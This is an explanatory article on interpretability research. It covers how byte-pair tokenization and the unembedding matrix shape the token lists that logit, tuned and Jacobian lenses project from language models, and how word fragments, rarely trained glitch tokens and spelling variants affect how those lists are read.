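# Word Fragments, Spelling Variants and English Bias in Token Lists Projected from Language Models

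## How a vector inside a model becomes a list of tokens

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A separate component, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens. Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary and can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte. From there until the output, the model handles only vectors, which are long rows of numbers with no obvious meaning to a person.

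To find out what one of these vectors contributes, researchers often score every token in the vocabulary against it, sort the tokens by score and read the top ones, which form the projected token list. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of techniques for studying the insides of language models, says this method needs few resources because it requires no labelled data or further training. The survey also reports a major conclusion based on the method, that models pass through English internally when they handle other languages. How much such a list can support depends on which strings the vocabulary contains, and so on how its makers built it.

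### Building the vocabulary

Virtually all current large language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), according to *Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026). BPE began in 1994 as a way to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text because translation systems of the time had room for only 30,000 to 50,000 words and failed on rare names and compounds. The procedure starts with the individual characters of a training corpus. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats both steps until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. That size equals the number of starting characters plus the number of merges.

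Their paper includes a toy corpus in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The corpus contains ten different letters, plus a symbol that marks the end of each word. The pair "e" + "s" occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". The pair "s" + "t" also occurs nine times, and the tie-breaking rule used here is to take whichever pair comes first.

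| Merge | Pair | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·es·t, w·i·d·es·t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo·w, lo·w·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low, low·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |

After four merges, the vocabulary has fourteen tokens. "low" is now a single token, but "newest", the most frequent word in the corpus, is still in four pieces. The tokenizer splits "lowest", which never occurred in the corpus, into "low" and "est". A token that is only part of a word, such as "est", is called a fragment.

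Two of the four tokens that the merges created, "es" and "lo", no longer occur anywhere in the segmented corpus. BPE merged them into longer tokens but kept them in the vocabulary. The same thing happens at full scale. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of tokens that rarely or never appear in a model's training data, gives the example of "TheNitrome" in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2, a remnant of the longer token "TheNitromeFan". BPE selects strings by frequency alone, without testing whether they mean anything.

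### Spaces and bytes

Before any counting starts, a pattern cuts the text into stretches that roughly match words, numbers and punctuation, and no merge may cross a cut. This avoids filling the vocabulary with variants of the same word. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) found that plain BPE used separate entries for "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". For GPT-2's vocabulary, they therefore blocked merges between different kinds of character, but made an exception for spaces because it improved compression considerably.

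The resulting pattern matches an optional space followed by a run of letters, and *SuperBPE* (Liu et al., 2025) reproduces a version of it. The pattern splits "the dog saw the cat" into "the", " dog", " saw", " the", " cat". Most English words in running text follow a space, so including the space in the token avoids encoding it separately. As a side effect, "the" and " the" are different strings, and each can have its own token.

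The cuts also limit an ordinary BPE token to at most one word. Schmidt and colleagues cite a figure that a trained BPE tokenizer encodes 75 to 90% of these stretches as a single token. They study two recent methods that are exceptions to the limit because they go on to merge neighbouring whole words into tokens such as " of the". Chinese is written without spaces, so a token can span more than one word even under ordinary BPE. Liu and colleagues found, for example, that the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o has one token for a phrase meaning "entertainment website". The limit is tighter for numbers in GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which cut digits into blocks of three, so no four-digit year is a single token in those models.

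A vocabulary has to cover every character that a user might type. Radford and colleagues calculated that a starting set with every character in Unicode, the standard catalogue of the world's scripts, would need over 130,000 entries before the first merge. They started instead from bytes, which have only 256 possible values. The usual encoding, UTF-8, uses one to four bytes per character: one for an unaccented English letter, two for a Cyrillic letter, and three for a letter of Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Sanskrit.

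Some tokens therefore hold only part of a character. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the opening of the *Rigveda*. The first letter, अ, consists of the bytes E0, A4 and 85, and the OpenAI tokenizer cl100k_base splits it into one token for E0 A4 and another for 85. The second is a byte token, meaning that it stands for a single byte. Neither token is a character by itself, so software that tries to print one shows the replacement character "�".

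Tokenizers in the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families include a token for each of the 256 bytes, alongside tokens for common characters. *Fishing for Magikarp* points out that UTF-8 never uses the bytes F5 to FF, so their tokens go untrained. These tokens are still in the vocabulary, so a projection scores them along with the rest.

### From a vector to a score

At each position in the text the model keeps a vector, the hidden state, which every layer reads and adds to. In the largest GPT-2 it has 1,600 numbers and passes through 48 layers. If h_ℓ is the hidden state that enters a layer and F_ℓ is what that layer computes from it, the update is

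h_ℓ₊₁ = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ).

After the last layer the model normalises the vector, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This matrix has one row per token: 50,257 rows in GPT-2. The score of token t is the dot product of its row u_t with the vector h, which means multiplying the two number by number and adding up the products:

score(t) = u_t · h.

The score is high when the row and the vector point in similar directions, and it rises further if either is longer. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

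An invented example with two dimensions and five tokens shows the whole operation. Normalisation is left aside, and the vector is (2, 1).

| Token | Row of W_U | Score | Probability | Probability if the vector is (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " dog" | (2, 1) | 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 | 65.7% | 86.7% |
| "dog" | (1.5, 1) | 1.5×2 + 1×1 = 4 | 24.2% | 11.7% |
| " cat" | (2, −1) | 2×2 − 1×1 = 3 | 8.9% | 1.6% |
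| "est" | (0, 1) | 0×2 + 1×1 = 1 | 1.2% | under 0.1% |
| " tax" | (−1, 0) | −1×2 + 0×1 = −2 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The projected token list is " dog", "dog", " cat", "est", " tax". Doubling the vector changes the tokens' probabilities but not their order. Reversing the vector's sign reverses the ranking, so the lowest-ranked tokens in the vocabulary come first. Both facts matter for what a projection yields, because researchers project several different kinds of vector.

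### Rankings and probabilities

Each layer of the model has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position alone. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, break the output of the feed-forward part into a sum over its neurons:

o = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … , where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ).

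Here x is the incoming hidden state, kᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, and f is a fixed non-linear function. The result, mᵢ, is the neuron's activation on this text. The vector vᵢ, called the neuron's value vector, holds its output weights. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 value vectors in each of its twelve layers, or 36,864 in total.

A value vector consists only of weights, so its projection, W_U vᵢ, is the same whatever text the model reads. One token list produced this way from GPT-2 contains "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for a common theme among the top 30 tokens in such lists.

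The projection gives only a ranking of tokens. Applying softmax to its scores would assume that the activation is exactly 1 and that the hidden state contains only this vector. On a real input, the activation sets the length of the contribution, and the last column of the table shows how large an effect length alone can have. In GPT-2 the activation can also be slightly negative, and the neuron then lowers the scores of the tokens at the top of its list. Projections of the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, which Zhang and colleagues also describe, likewise give only a ranking. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few recurring directions.

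The output o of a whole feed-forward part on one input is a different object because it includes the activations. So is the output of an attention head, one of the parallel units of the attention part. Since W_U(x + o) = W_U x + W_U o, projecting o gives the amount that the sublayer adds to each token's score, if we ignore normalisation, as Geva and colleagues do in their formulas. They report that their findings also hold with normalisation. The sizes of these amounts are meaningful, but they are changes in scores, not probabilities.

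A layer can raise a token's score and still lower its probability, because softmax computes each token's probability relative to the scores of all the others. Geva and colleagues are therefore not quite right to treat a positive change in a token's score as a rise in its probability. Suppose a layer adds (−1, 3) to the example vector (2, 1). The score of " dog" rises from 5 to 6, but its probability falls from 66% to 57% because the scores of "dog" and "est" rise more.

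Only a whole hidden state yields probabilities that correspond to a prediction. After the last layer, they are the model's actual prediction. At an earlier layer, they are what the model would predict if it stopped there and went straight to the output step. Zhang and colleagues write a single formula with a softmax for every kind of object. That formula turns any vector into probabilities, so getting probabilities from a projection is no evidence that they mean something.

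### Three lenses for a hidden state

The hypothetical just described is the logit lens ("logit" is the technical word for a score before softmax):

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U norm(h_ℓ),

where norm is the model's own final normalisation. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in the post *interpreting GPT* (2020), after noticing that GPT-2's intermediate states, put through the output step, gave sensible guesses that gradually approached the final one. In one of the examples the text broke off after "an aut", and the top guess at some layers was "oreceptor" before it settled on the correct "oregressive".

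According to the post, this did not have to work. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and W_U would then produce nonsense. The post's explanation is that each layer only adds to the vector it receives, and training favours many small changes over a few large ones, so the layers tend to keep to one coordinate system.

In some models they do not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that the final hidden state equals h_ℓ plus everything the later layers add, and that the logit lens sets this addition to zero. If the later layers add something far from zero on average, the lens gives W_U a kind of vector that it never receives in normal operation. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token itself rather than a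 plausible continuation.

They also measured bias, meaning how far the lens's average probability for each token is from the model's final average. The bias was about 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two finished models of very different sizes, differ by 0.0068 bits. So a token can rank high at a middle layer simply because the lens inflates its probability there on every text.

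Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a correction for each layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

The vector b_ℓ represents what the later layers add on average, and the matrix A_ℓ translates from the coordinates of layer ℓ to those of the last layer. Training adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ, not the model, to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. This requires a fitting corpus, the text used to estimate the correction. Belrose and colleagues used 250 steps of 2¹⁸ tokens, about 65 million in total, and obtained much lower bias and better predictions at every depth.

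Training the tuned lens to reproduce the model's final prediction also rewards it for showing the answer before the model has computed it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that on prompts requiring an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the final output and miss the step. They rate it below even the plain logit lens for inspecting internal computation.

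Their own method is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities; here each entry gives the change in one number of a final hidden state per small change in one number of h_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues compute it from a position t to the same position and every later one, t′, and average over positions and over a fitting corpus of one thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all prompts

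JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The top of the list then shows the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to write, now or later, on average over many contexts. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves the hidden state unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. The two lenses give similar lists in the last several layers. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens still returns readable words where the logit lens returns mostly noise, but in roughly the first third of the model both return mostly noise.

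The "later" in "now or later" usually means soon. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured which pairs of positions carry the sensitivity that J_ℓ averages. A small minority carry most of it, mainly pairs in which t′ is close to t, along with a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, much of the text. A lens built from only the 10 to 20% of positions with the strongest effects recovered the correct intermediate concepts more often. They also prove that J_ℓ equals the best linear predictor of the averaged future states if hidden states are normally distributed. Real hidden states are not exactly normal, and the error is largest in early layers, which fits the noise that Gurnee and colleagues saw there.

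### The limit that the vocabulary sets

All three lenses and the projection of a value vector end with a multiplication by W_U. A better lens changes the vector multiplied by W_U and can reorder the list completely, but it cannot add a row to W_U. A projected list can therefore contain only strings that are single tokens in the vocabulary.

In the toy vocabulary built above, no vector can put "newest" on the list. The closest a projection can come is "est" or "n". Gurnee and colleagues name the same restriction among the shortcomings of their lens, since many important concepts take more than one token to write. In one of their experiments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 copies out a sentence containing "crookedly", which its tokenizer splits into pieces that include "ook" and "edly". At the position of "ook", the lens readout in the final layers is "edly". This is the correct next token,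 but someone who sees only the list would hardly recognize it as a word.

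## Fragments in the list and what they can mean

The fragment "edly" in that readout is easy to explain because the text shows which word it completes. A value vector has no accompanying text, so the same string could be at the top of its list for several reasons, some unrelated to meaning.

Geva and colleagues hand-picked ten value vectors from a 24-layer GPT-2 because their top tokens looked coherent and harmless, and printed the top ten tokens of each. One list consists of "transparency", "disclosure", "clearer", "parency", "iquette", "humility", "modesty", "disclosures", "accountability" and "safer". Another has "erning" and "reconc" among words such as "respectful", "fair" and "neutral". Nine of the hundred tokens are only part of a word. The share may well be higher in lists that were not chosen for coherence.

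### How a token's row gets its direction

A token's rank depends on its row in W_U, and the texts in which the token occurs shape that row during training. Each time the model predicts a next token, training adjusts every row. With plain gradient descent, the row of token t changes by

Δu_t = η (y_t − p_t) h,

where h is the final hidden state after normalisation, η is a small step size, p_t is the probability that the model gave to t, and y_t is 1 if t really came next and 0 if it did not. A row therefore moves towards the hidden states that its token followed, and slightly away from all the others. It comes to reflect the contexts in which the tokenizer used the token, whether or not the string means anything by itself.

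### First pieces and continuations

When the vocabulary has no single token for a word, the model has to predict the word's first piece wherever that word comes next in the training text. Training therefore moves that piece's row towards contexts that call for the whole word. This would explain why "reconc" appears beside "respectful" and "neutral", as a stand-in for "reconcile" or a related word. A hidden state may already represent the whole word, even when the list shows only its first piece.

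"shouldn" is the easiest fragment to interpret in the ten lists. It appears with "should", "ought" and "MUST". GPT-2's tokenization pattern ends a run of letters at an apostrophe, and "shouldn't" is the only common word that starts with "shouldn".

For a hidden state, one can test a suspected first piece of a word by adding it to the text and letting the model continue. If the model nearly always finishes the same word, the fragment stands for that word. A quicker check is to look for a leading space, since a GPT-2 token that continues a word never has one. A token without a leading space may still start a word, because words after a bracket or a quotation mark also lack one. Printed lists often don't show whether a token has a leading space. In the lists from Geva and colleagues, "thank" and "thanks" each appear several times because the table omits special characters.

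A model learns the unembedding row for a continuation token from positions where a word is half finished. The hidden state at those positions has to reflect both the letters already read and the topic, and either could bring the token to the top of a list. To check a hidden state, one can join the fragment to the token just read, as with "ook" and "edly", and then replace the half-finished word with a complete one on the same subject. The fragment should drop out of the list if it was there to complete the word, and stay if it was there for its topic.

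A value vector has no current token for a fragment to attach to, so the evidence has to come from its neuron's activations. If the neuron fires mostly on one half-finished word, the fragment completes that word. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, collected data that can be used for this check. They ran 2 million tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, through two models and recorded how strongly each neuron responded at each position.

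The list alone is not enough to interpret a fragment such as "parency". It looks like a continuation, but the vocabulary also contains "transparency" as a single token, so the tokenizer uses "parency" only for spellings that the longer token does not match. The fragment may be little more than a leftover from building the vocabulary, and its row may have had little training of its own.

### Pieces that unrelated words share

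The letters "str" begin "string", "street" and "strong", which have no meaning in common. A large English vocabulary normally has a whole token for each of these words, so the tokenizer doesn't use "str" for them. It uses "str" for rarer words, perhaps "strum" or "strident", and the token's single row has to represent all of them.

As a simplified case, suppose a piece occurs equally often in n unrelated contexts, whose directions are at right angles to one another. Training pulls the piece's row equally towards each direction. If the row has length 1, its score against a vector of length 1 that points exactly along one of these directions is 1/√n. For nine contexts the score is 0.33, while a whole word found in only one context would score 1. By this estimate, a widely shared piece should seldom reach the top of a list about a single topic.

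But training also changes the hidden states. The last layers can learn to map many different words to a single direction that makes the model write "str". A value vector that contributes to this conversion reflects spelling, so the other tokens on its list don't have to be related in meaning.

Running the tokenizer over a large corpus shows which words contain a shared piece and how often each occurs. If one word accounts for almost all the occurrences, the fragment is as informative as that word. If the occurrences are spread over many words, only the rest of the list or the neuron's activations can narrow down the candidates. One of the ten GPT-2 lists contains "free", "fit", "legal", "sound", "qualified" and "leg". The other words make "legitimate" a better guess for "leg" than the body part, but it is still a guess. They are little help with "und" and "pless", which are also in the list.

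### Tokens that the model rarely saw in training

If a token never comes next in the training text, y_t is 0 at every step. Its row then only moves away from hidden states, and the rows of other such tokens move in much the same way. According to *Fishing for Magikarp*, these rows therefore come to share a direction, which the model can use to give all of these tokens very low scores. Such tokens are often called glitch tokens, because some of them make a model produce nonsense when they occur in a prompt.

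Rarely trained tokens usually result from a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo v1.7 7B use the same tokenizer, and GPT-NeoX was also trained on the text used to build it. The study confirmed 10 rarely trained tokens in GPT-NeoX and 178 in OLMo. Whether a token is rarely trained therefore depends on the model and cannot be determined from the string alone. Very little text can create such a token. One source file with solutions to a word game put "Ostschwizertütsch", the name of a group of Swiss German dialects, into the vocabulary of the code model StarCoder2.

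The study's detection method starts from tokens that almost certainly never occurred, such as placeholders for unused entries. It averages their rows into a reference vector, u_ref, and computes the cosine distance of every other row from it:

distance(t) = 1 − (u_t · u_ref) / (|u_t| |u_ref|).

A small distance makes a token a candidate, and this is the main indicator for models that use one matrix for both input and output. For models with a separate input matrix, the study mainly used the length of a token's input row, which usually stays small or shrinks towards zero if the token never occurs in training. The study then took the 2% of tokens that the indicator ranked as most suspect and prompted the model to repeat each one. A token counted as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. Typically 5 to 50% of the candidates were confirmed, or 0.1 to 1% of the whole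 vocabulary.

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that these tokens cluster, and uses that finding to build a detector. The detector finds 63% of them on average, so a token that such a detector doesn't flag can still be a glitch token.

Normal hidden states point away from the shared direction, but a single value vector need not. If one points even slightly towards it, the scores of many rarely trained tokens rise together. Geva and colleagues found small groups of value vectors in the upper layers that promote generally unlikely tokens. Their neurons were active mainly when the input had at most three tokens or the next token was easy to guess. Geva and colleagues suggest that these vectors pass on a prediction the model has already made, without changing its top candidates. If so, the strings on such a list give no information about the neuron's subject.

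The length of a row also affects the score, so an unusually long row can reach the top of many unrelated lists. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, subtract the average row from each row and divide the result by its length before they look for the tokens that represent an attention head. They report that the division reduces the weight of less interpretable tokens. An easy check is to produce a list with and without this step, since any tokens that disappear were there because of length or the average row. The step does not remove a direction that many rows share, so the cosine test is still necessary.

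### Two readings of the old spellings in Gemma

What a list seems to show about a model's training can depend on whether its tokens are rarely trained or ordinary. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026), a single-author preprint from the company Mgnite, applies singular value decomposition to W_U. The technique finds the directions along which the rows, taken together, extend furthest. Miyashita ranks the tokens along each direction and measures how similar the rows of the top 20 are.

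In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the most compact group of tokens has an average cosine similarity of 0.88. Most of them are words with the long s of early printing, such as "itſelf" and "myſelf". Miyashita infers that Gemma's training data included a lot of text printed before the nineteenth century, enough to dominate the structure of W_U.

*Fishing for Magikarp* suggests another explanation. In the first generation of Gemma models, it found many rarely trained tokens containing the long s (ſ), including the German "müſſen". If the long-s tokens in Gemma 2 are also rarely trained, that alone would make their rows form a tight group. Old books in the tokenizer's corpus would explain why these tokens exist, and the model might have seen few such books in training.

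This is a conjecture. Neither paper makes the comparison, and the two papers cover different generations of the model. Researchers could easily test it by measuring how far the long-s rows are from those of known unused tokens and by asking Gemma 2 to repeat the words. Until someone does, the compactness of the group is weak evidence about the model's training data.

### Lists with no message

Fragments can also fill a list because the vector has no useful relation to the vocabulary. Even a random vector yields a top ten. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) projects the weights of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states. At layer 0 the top tokens include "aea", "cko", "cheon" and "elman". The paper reports no meaningful tokens for any model, dataset or layer, though a probe can still be accurate when its list is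 gibberish. It concludes that the probes probably do not work through directions that people can read as words.

The ten tokens in the list for layer 3 include "qat", "Quin", "quin" and "quiv". Someone told to look for patterns might well report one. Researchers who claim that lists are interpretable therefore need to measure how often people find patterns in lists from random vectors.

### The annotation study of 2022

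Geva and colleagues provided such a figure by comparing GPT-2 with WikiLM, which has a word-level vocabulary and so produces none of the fragments that BPE creates. They sampled ten value vectors from every layer of each model, 280 in all, and gave each vector's top 30 tokens to graduate students in language processing.

The students looked for patterns shared by at least four tokens, described each one and classified it as semantic, such as mammals, or syntactic, such as past-tense verbs. The instructions also list words that start with "dis-" as a syntactic pattern, so shared spelling could count. For WikiLM there was a third class, names, because they make up much of its vocabulary. The baseline used ten random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

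| | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 267,744 words | 50,257 subwords |
| Training text | WikiText-103 | WebText |
| Layers | 16 | 12 |
| Value vectors per layer | 4,096 | 3,072 |
| Activation function | ReLU | GeLU |
| Separate class for names | yes | no |
| Descriptions of the words supplied | yes | no |
| Value vectors annotated | 160 | 120 |
| Top tokens tied to a concept | 55.1% | 37% |
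| The same for random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| The same for whole feed-forward outputs | 39.4% | 46% |

In both models, the students linked more than twice as many tokens to a concept for real vectors as for random ones. The difference was larger for semantic patterns in GPT-2, which covered 24.9% of the tokens from value vectors and 4% of those from random ones. This is good evidence that the projections contain something a person can recognise, but the students could not match 63% of GPT-2's top tokens to any pattern.

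The authors regard their figures as underestimates. Each vector took 8.5 minutes on average, or about 40 hours for all 280, and the students had to judge tokens without context. The authors list uncommon words, words with several meanings and subwords among the difficulties, and acknowledge that the method's success may depend on the tokenizer.

### Did fragments lower GPT-2's figure?

The study cannot show that fragments caused the gap of 18 percentage points between the two models, because the models also differ in training text, size and design, and the students did slightly different tasks for each.

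For WikiLM, the authors attached a short definition to each word, from the WordNet dictionary or Wikipedia. These definitions could help with rare words but were not always apt. In the paper's sample annotation, 24 of the 30 tokens have the label "positions/directions". The token "hind" fits this pattern but has no label, and its definition describes a spotted fish.

Fragments could explain GPT-2's lower rates even though the two models look equally interpretable relative to chance. The rate for real vectors is 2.4 times the random rate in WikiLM and 2.3 times in GPT-2. If 30% of GPT-2's top tokens were pieces that fitted no pattern, its real and random rates would both fall by 30% and their ratio would not change. GPT-2's actual rates are lower than WikiLM's by 33% for real vectors and 30% for random ones.

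The ratio is not very robust either. Subtracting the random rate instead of dividing by it leaves 32 points for WikiLM and 21 for GPT-2, which looks like a real difference. Each random rate comes from only ten vectors, or 300 tokens, and the two rates measure different things. The students found no semantic or syntactic pattern in WikiLM's random vectors, so the whole 22.7% must be names. GPT-2 had no class for names, and 4 of its 16 points were semantic and the rest presumably syntactic.

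The last row of the table gives another reason for caution, because GPT-2 has the higher rate for the outputs of whole feed-forward parts. Most of its 46% comes from very common words and punctuation, which are nearly always whole tokens. Without them, the rates are 11.8% for GPT-2 and 19.7% for WikiLM. The kind of vector and the counting rules can therefore change which model has the higher rate, even though the vocabularies stay the same.

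A controlled comparison would train two models of the same design on the same text with different tokenizers. Other things would also change, since a larger vocabulary adds rows to W_U and splits the text into fewer tokens. The experimenters would have to decide whether to match parameters, amount of text or training steps. The annotators would need the same pattern classes and descriptions for both models, and ideally would not know which model a list came from. The baseline should include far more than ten random vectors.

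A quicker test could use the existing GPT-2 annotations. Researchers would mark each token as a whole word or a fragment, then calculate the share of whole words tied to a concept. If that share were close to 55%, fragments would be a plausible explanation for the gap, but if it stayed near 37%, they could hardly be the main one. The test might underestimate their effect, because fragments can also displace whole words and leave a pattern with fewer than the four tokens it needs.

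The 2022 percentages, including the 37%, are too old to serve as estimates for current models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and newer vocabularies are much larger, with 128,256 tokens in Llama 3 and 256,000 in Gemma. A larger vocabulary can hold more words as single tokens, but it also has room for more scripts and more rarely trained tokens.

### Replacing the annotators

Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model write the descriptions, and tested them by whether they predict what a neuron responds to. Their starting point is the shape of the whole set of scores, which they measure by kurtosis:

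kurtosis = average of ((z_t − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3.

Here z_t is the score of token t, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. The value is zero for a normal distribution and high if a few tokens have scores far from the rest. Earlier work had linked certain neurons to a single concept each. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and than 95% in OLMo-7B.

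A few outlier rows can produce the same signal, because kurtosis raises each deviation to the fourth power. In a vocabulary of 256,000, a single token 30 standard deviations from the mean adds about 3 to the kurtosis. The authors exclude known glitch tokens because their extreme vector lengths would otherwise pull the search toward them.

Their method then looks for directions close to a neuron's weight vector with the highest possible kurtosis, and describes each one separately, using its top 50 tokens and the texts that match it best. To test a description, a language model writes 40 examples that fit it and 40 that do not. The description passes if the neuron responds significantly more strongly to the first set. Between 46% and 71% of descriptions passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. These rates are not comparable with the 2022 percentages,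 which measured whether people saw a theme in the tokens.

A simpler way to separate a neuron's concepts was also tested on Gemma 2. It involved taking the top tokens of the ordinary projected list, removing them, taking the next ones, and so on. This did no better than chance, which is evidence against reading further down a projected list to find a neuron's other concepts.

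## Spelling variants of one word and ways to group tokens

The top words in a projected list often appear again further down in a different spelling. A common English word usually has several tokens, including one with a leading space, one without, one with a capital letter and perhaps a plural. These variants occur in similar contexts, so training gives them similar rows in W_U. A vector that scores one highly therefore tends to score the others highly too.

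He, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Sparse Readout Prism* that variants of one word can fill most of a list. In Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba, they subtracted the row for " insect" from the row for " bug" and ranked the other rows by how closely they align with the difference, in either direction. Ten of the twelve closest tokens are forms of "bug", such as " Bug", "BUG" and " buggy". The other two are " insects" and a Chinese token for insect. Tokens related to the software sense, such as "debug", "glitch" and "flaw", rank just below these and align about half as well. When " error" replaces " insect", the top 30 tokens are all pieces, spellings or translations of the two words.

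This is a hard case because a direction built from the row for " bug" will lie close to the other spellings of "bug", while a value vector may not lie so close to any single word. Still, someone who read only the first ten tokens would learn which word was involved but nothing about its sense.

Spelling variants can also make lists look more interpretable than they are. In the 2022 annotation study, the students recorded a pattern if at least four tokens shared it, so four spellings of "thank" could count as a pattern. WikiLM's word-level vocabulary has no variants with a leading space, so this effect would raise GPT-2's rate relative to WikiLM's, while word fragments would lower it.

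### Probability split between spellings

In a token list from a hidden state, variants also split a word's probability across several tokens. Suppose a lens gives " cat" a probability of 0.20, " dog" 0.14, "dog" 0.10, " Dog" 0.08 and " dogs" 0.08. The top token is " cat", but the four forms of "dog" have a total probability of 0.40, twice that of " cat". These probabilities can be added because only one token can come next.

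Three simple rules group tokens by their spelling. The first strips leading spaces, the second ignores capital letters ("case folding"), and the third replaces each word with its dictionary form ("lemmatising"). Applying them in that order changes the example as follows.

| Rule | Token that joins " dog" | Dog group | " cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Strip spaces | "dog" | 0.24 | 0.20 |
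| Fold case | " Dog" | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Lemmatise | " dogs" | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The grouping has to cover the whole vocabulary, because the five listed tokens hold only 0.60 of the probability. Some of the rest could be on "cat", " Cat", " cats" and other forms ranked too low to appear in the list. If those forms together held more than 0.20, "cat" would come first after all.

### What spelling rules lose

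Stripping spaces from tokens removes the quickest clue to whether a token starts a word or continues one. For example, the token "dog" after "bull" completes "bulldog", but a grouped list would count it as the word "dog".

Case folding merges names and acronyms with ordinary words. It groups "US" with "us", "AIDS" with "aids", and the company Apple with the fruit. In German, which capitalises all nouns, it would group "Essen" (food, or the city) with "essen" (to eat).

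Lemmatising distorts a token list the most. "Leaves" can come from "leaf" or "leave", and "saw" can be a tool or the past tense of "see". A lemmatiser normally uses the surrounding sentence to decide, but a projected list has none. The list also contains fragments, which either have no dictionary form, like "edly", or look like a different word, like the "leg" that probably stood for "legitimate". Lemmatising also removes endings, which are sometimes what the tokens have in common. If a value vector promotes past-tense verbs, lemmatising its list leaves a set of unrelated verbs.

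The safest practice is to keep the original list and apply the rules one at a time, as in the table. Stripping spaces alone puts "dog" ahead of " cat" there, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the two riskier steps. None of the rules can join "dog" with "hound" or with the French "chien", because they compare only letters.

### Adding up the tokens that can start a word

These rules also need a single token for the word. For words without one, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, add up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word. They used this sum to follow a word and its English translation through the layers of Meta's Llama-2 with the logit lens. For a word w it is

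P(w) := Σ P(next token = t), over all t in Start(w).

Start(w) contains every token in the vocabulary that is a prefix of w, with or without a leading space. For "flower", it includes "f", "fl" and "flow". For 花, the Chinese word for flower, it includes the character's own token and the byte token E8, which is the first of the character's three bytes.

The sum includes short prefixes because the model can't always write a word as a single token. The prompts end with an opening quotation mark, so the next word has no leading space. If the vocabulary holds that word only with a leading space, the model has to begin it with a shorter piece, which a sum over whole-word tokens would miss. Such a sum would also miss most of the Russian words in the experiment, which have no single token.

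The cost is that "f" counts in full towards "flower", although it begins many other words. The probability that the model really writes w also depends on how it continues:

P(model writes w) = Σ P(t) × P(rest of w | t) ≤ Σ P(t).

So the sum over Start(w) is an upper limit. Suppose " flower" has a probability of 0.30, " fl" 0.04 and " f" 0.06, and the model would complete "flower" one time in four after " fl" and one time in sixty after " f". The sum over Start(w) is 0.40, but the actual probability of "flower" is 0.30 + 0.01 + 0.001, or about 0.31.

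The excess is largest for words that have their own token. If the vocabulary contains " flower", the model learned to predict " f" for other words, as with "str". The Chinese sum has the same problem. In UTF-8, the byte E8 begins 4,096 characters, and Llama-2's tokenizer uses byte tokens only for characters that have no token. 花 has its own token, so probability on E8 almost certainly belongs to some other character.

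At the last layer, researchers can remove the excess by running the model on from each prefix and multiplying the prefix's probability by that of the continuation. A lens at a middle layer gives probabilities for only one token, so the continuation's probability is unavailable. Leaving out prefixes shorter than three letters would be a crude substitute, and it could also remove the correct first piece of a rare word.

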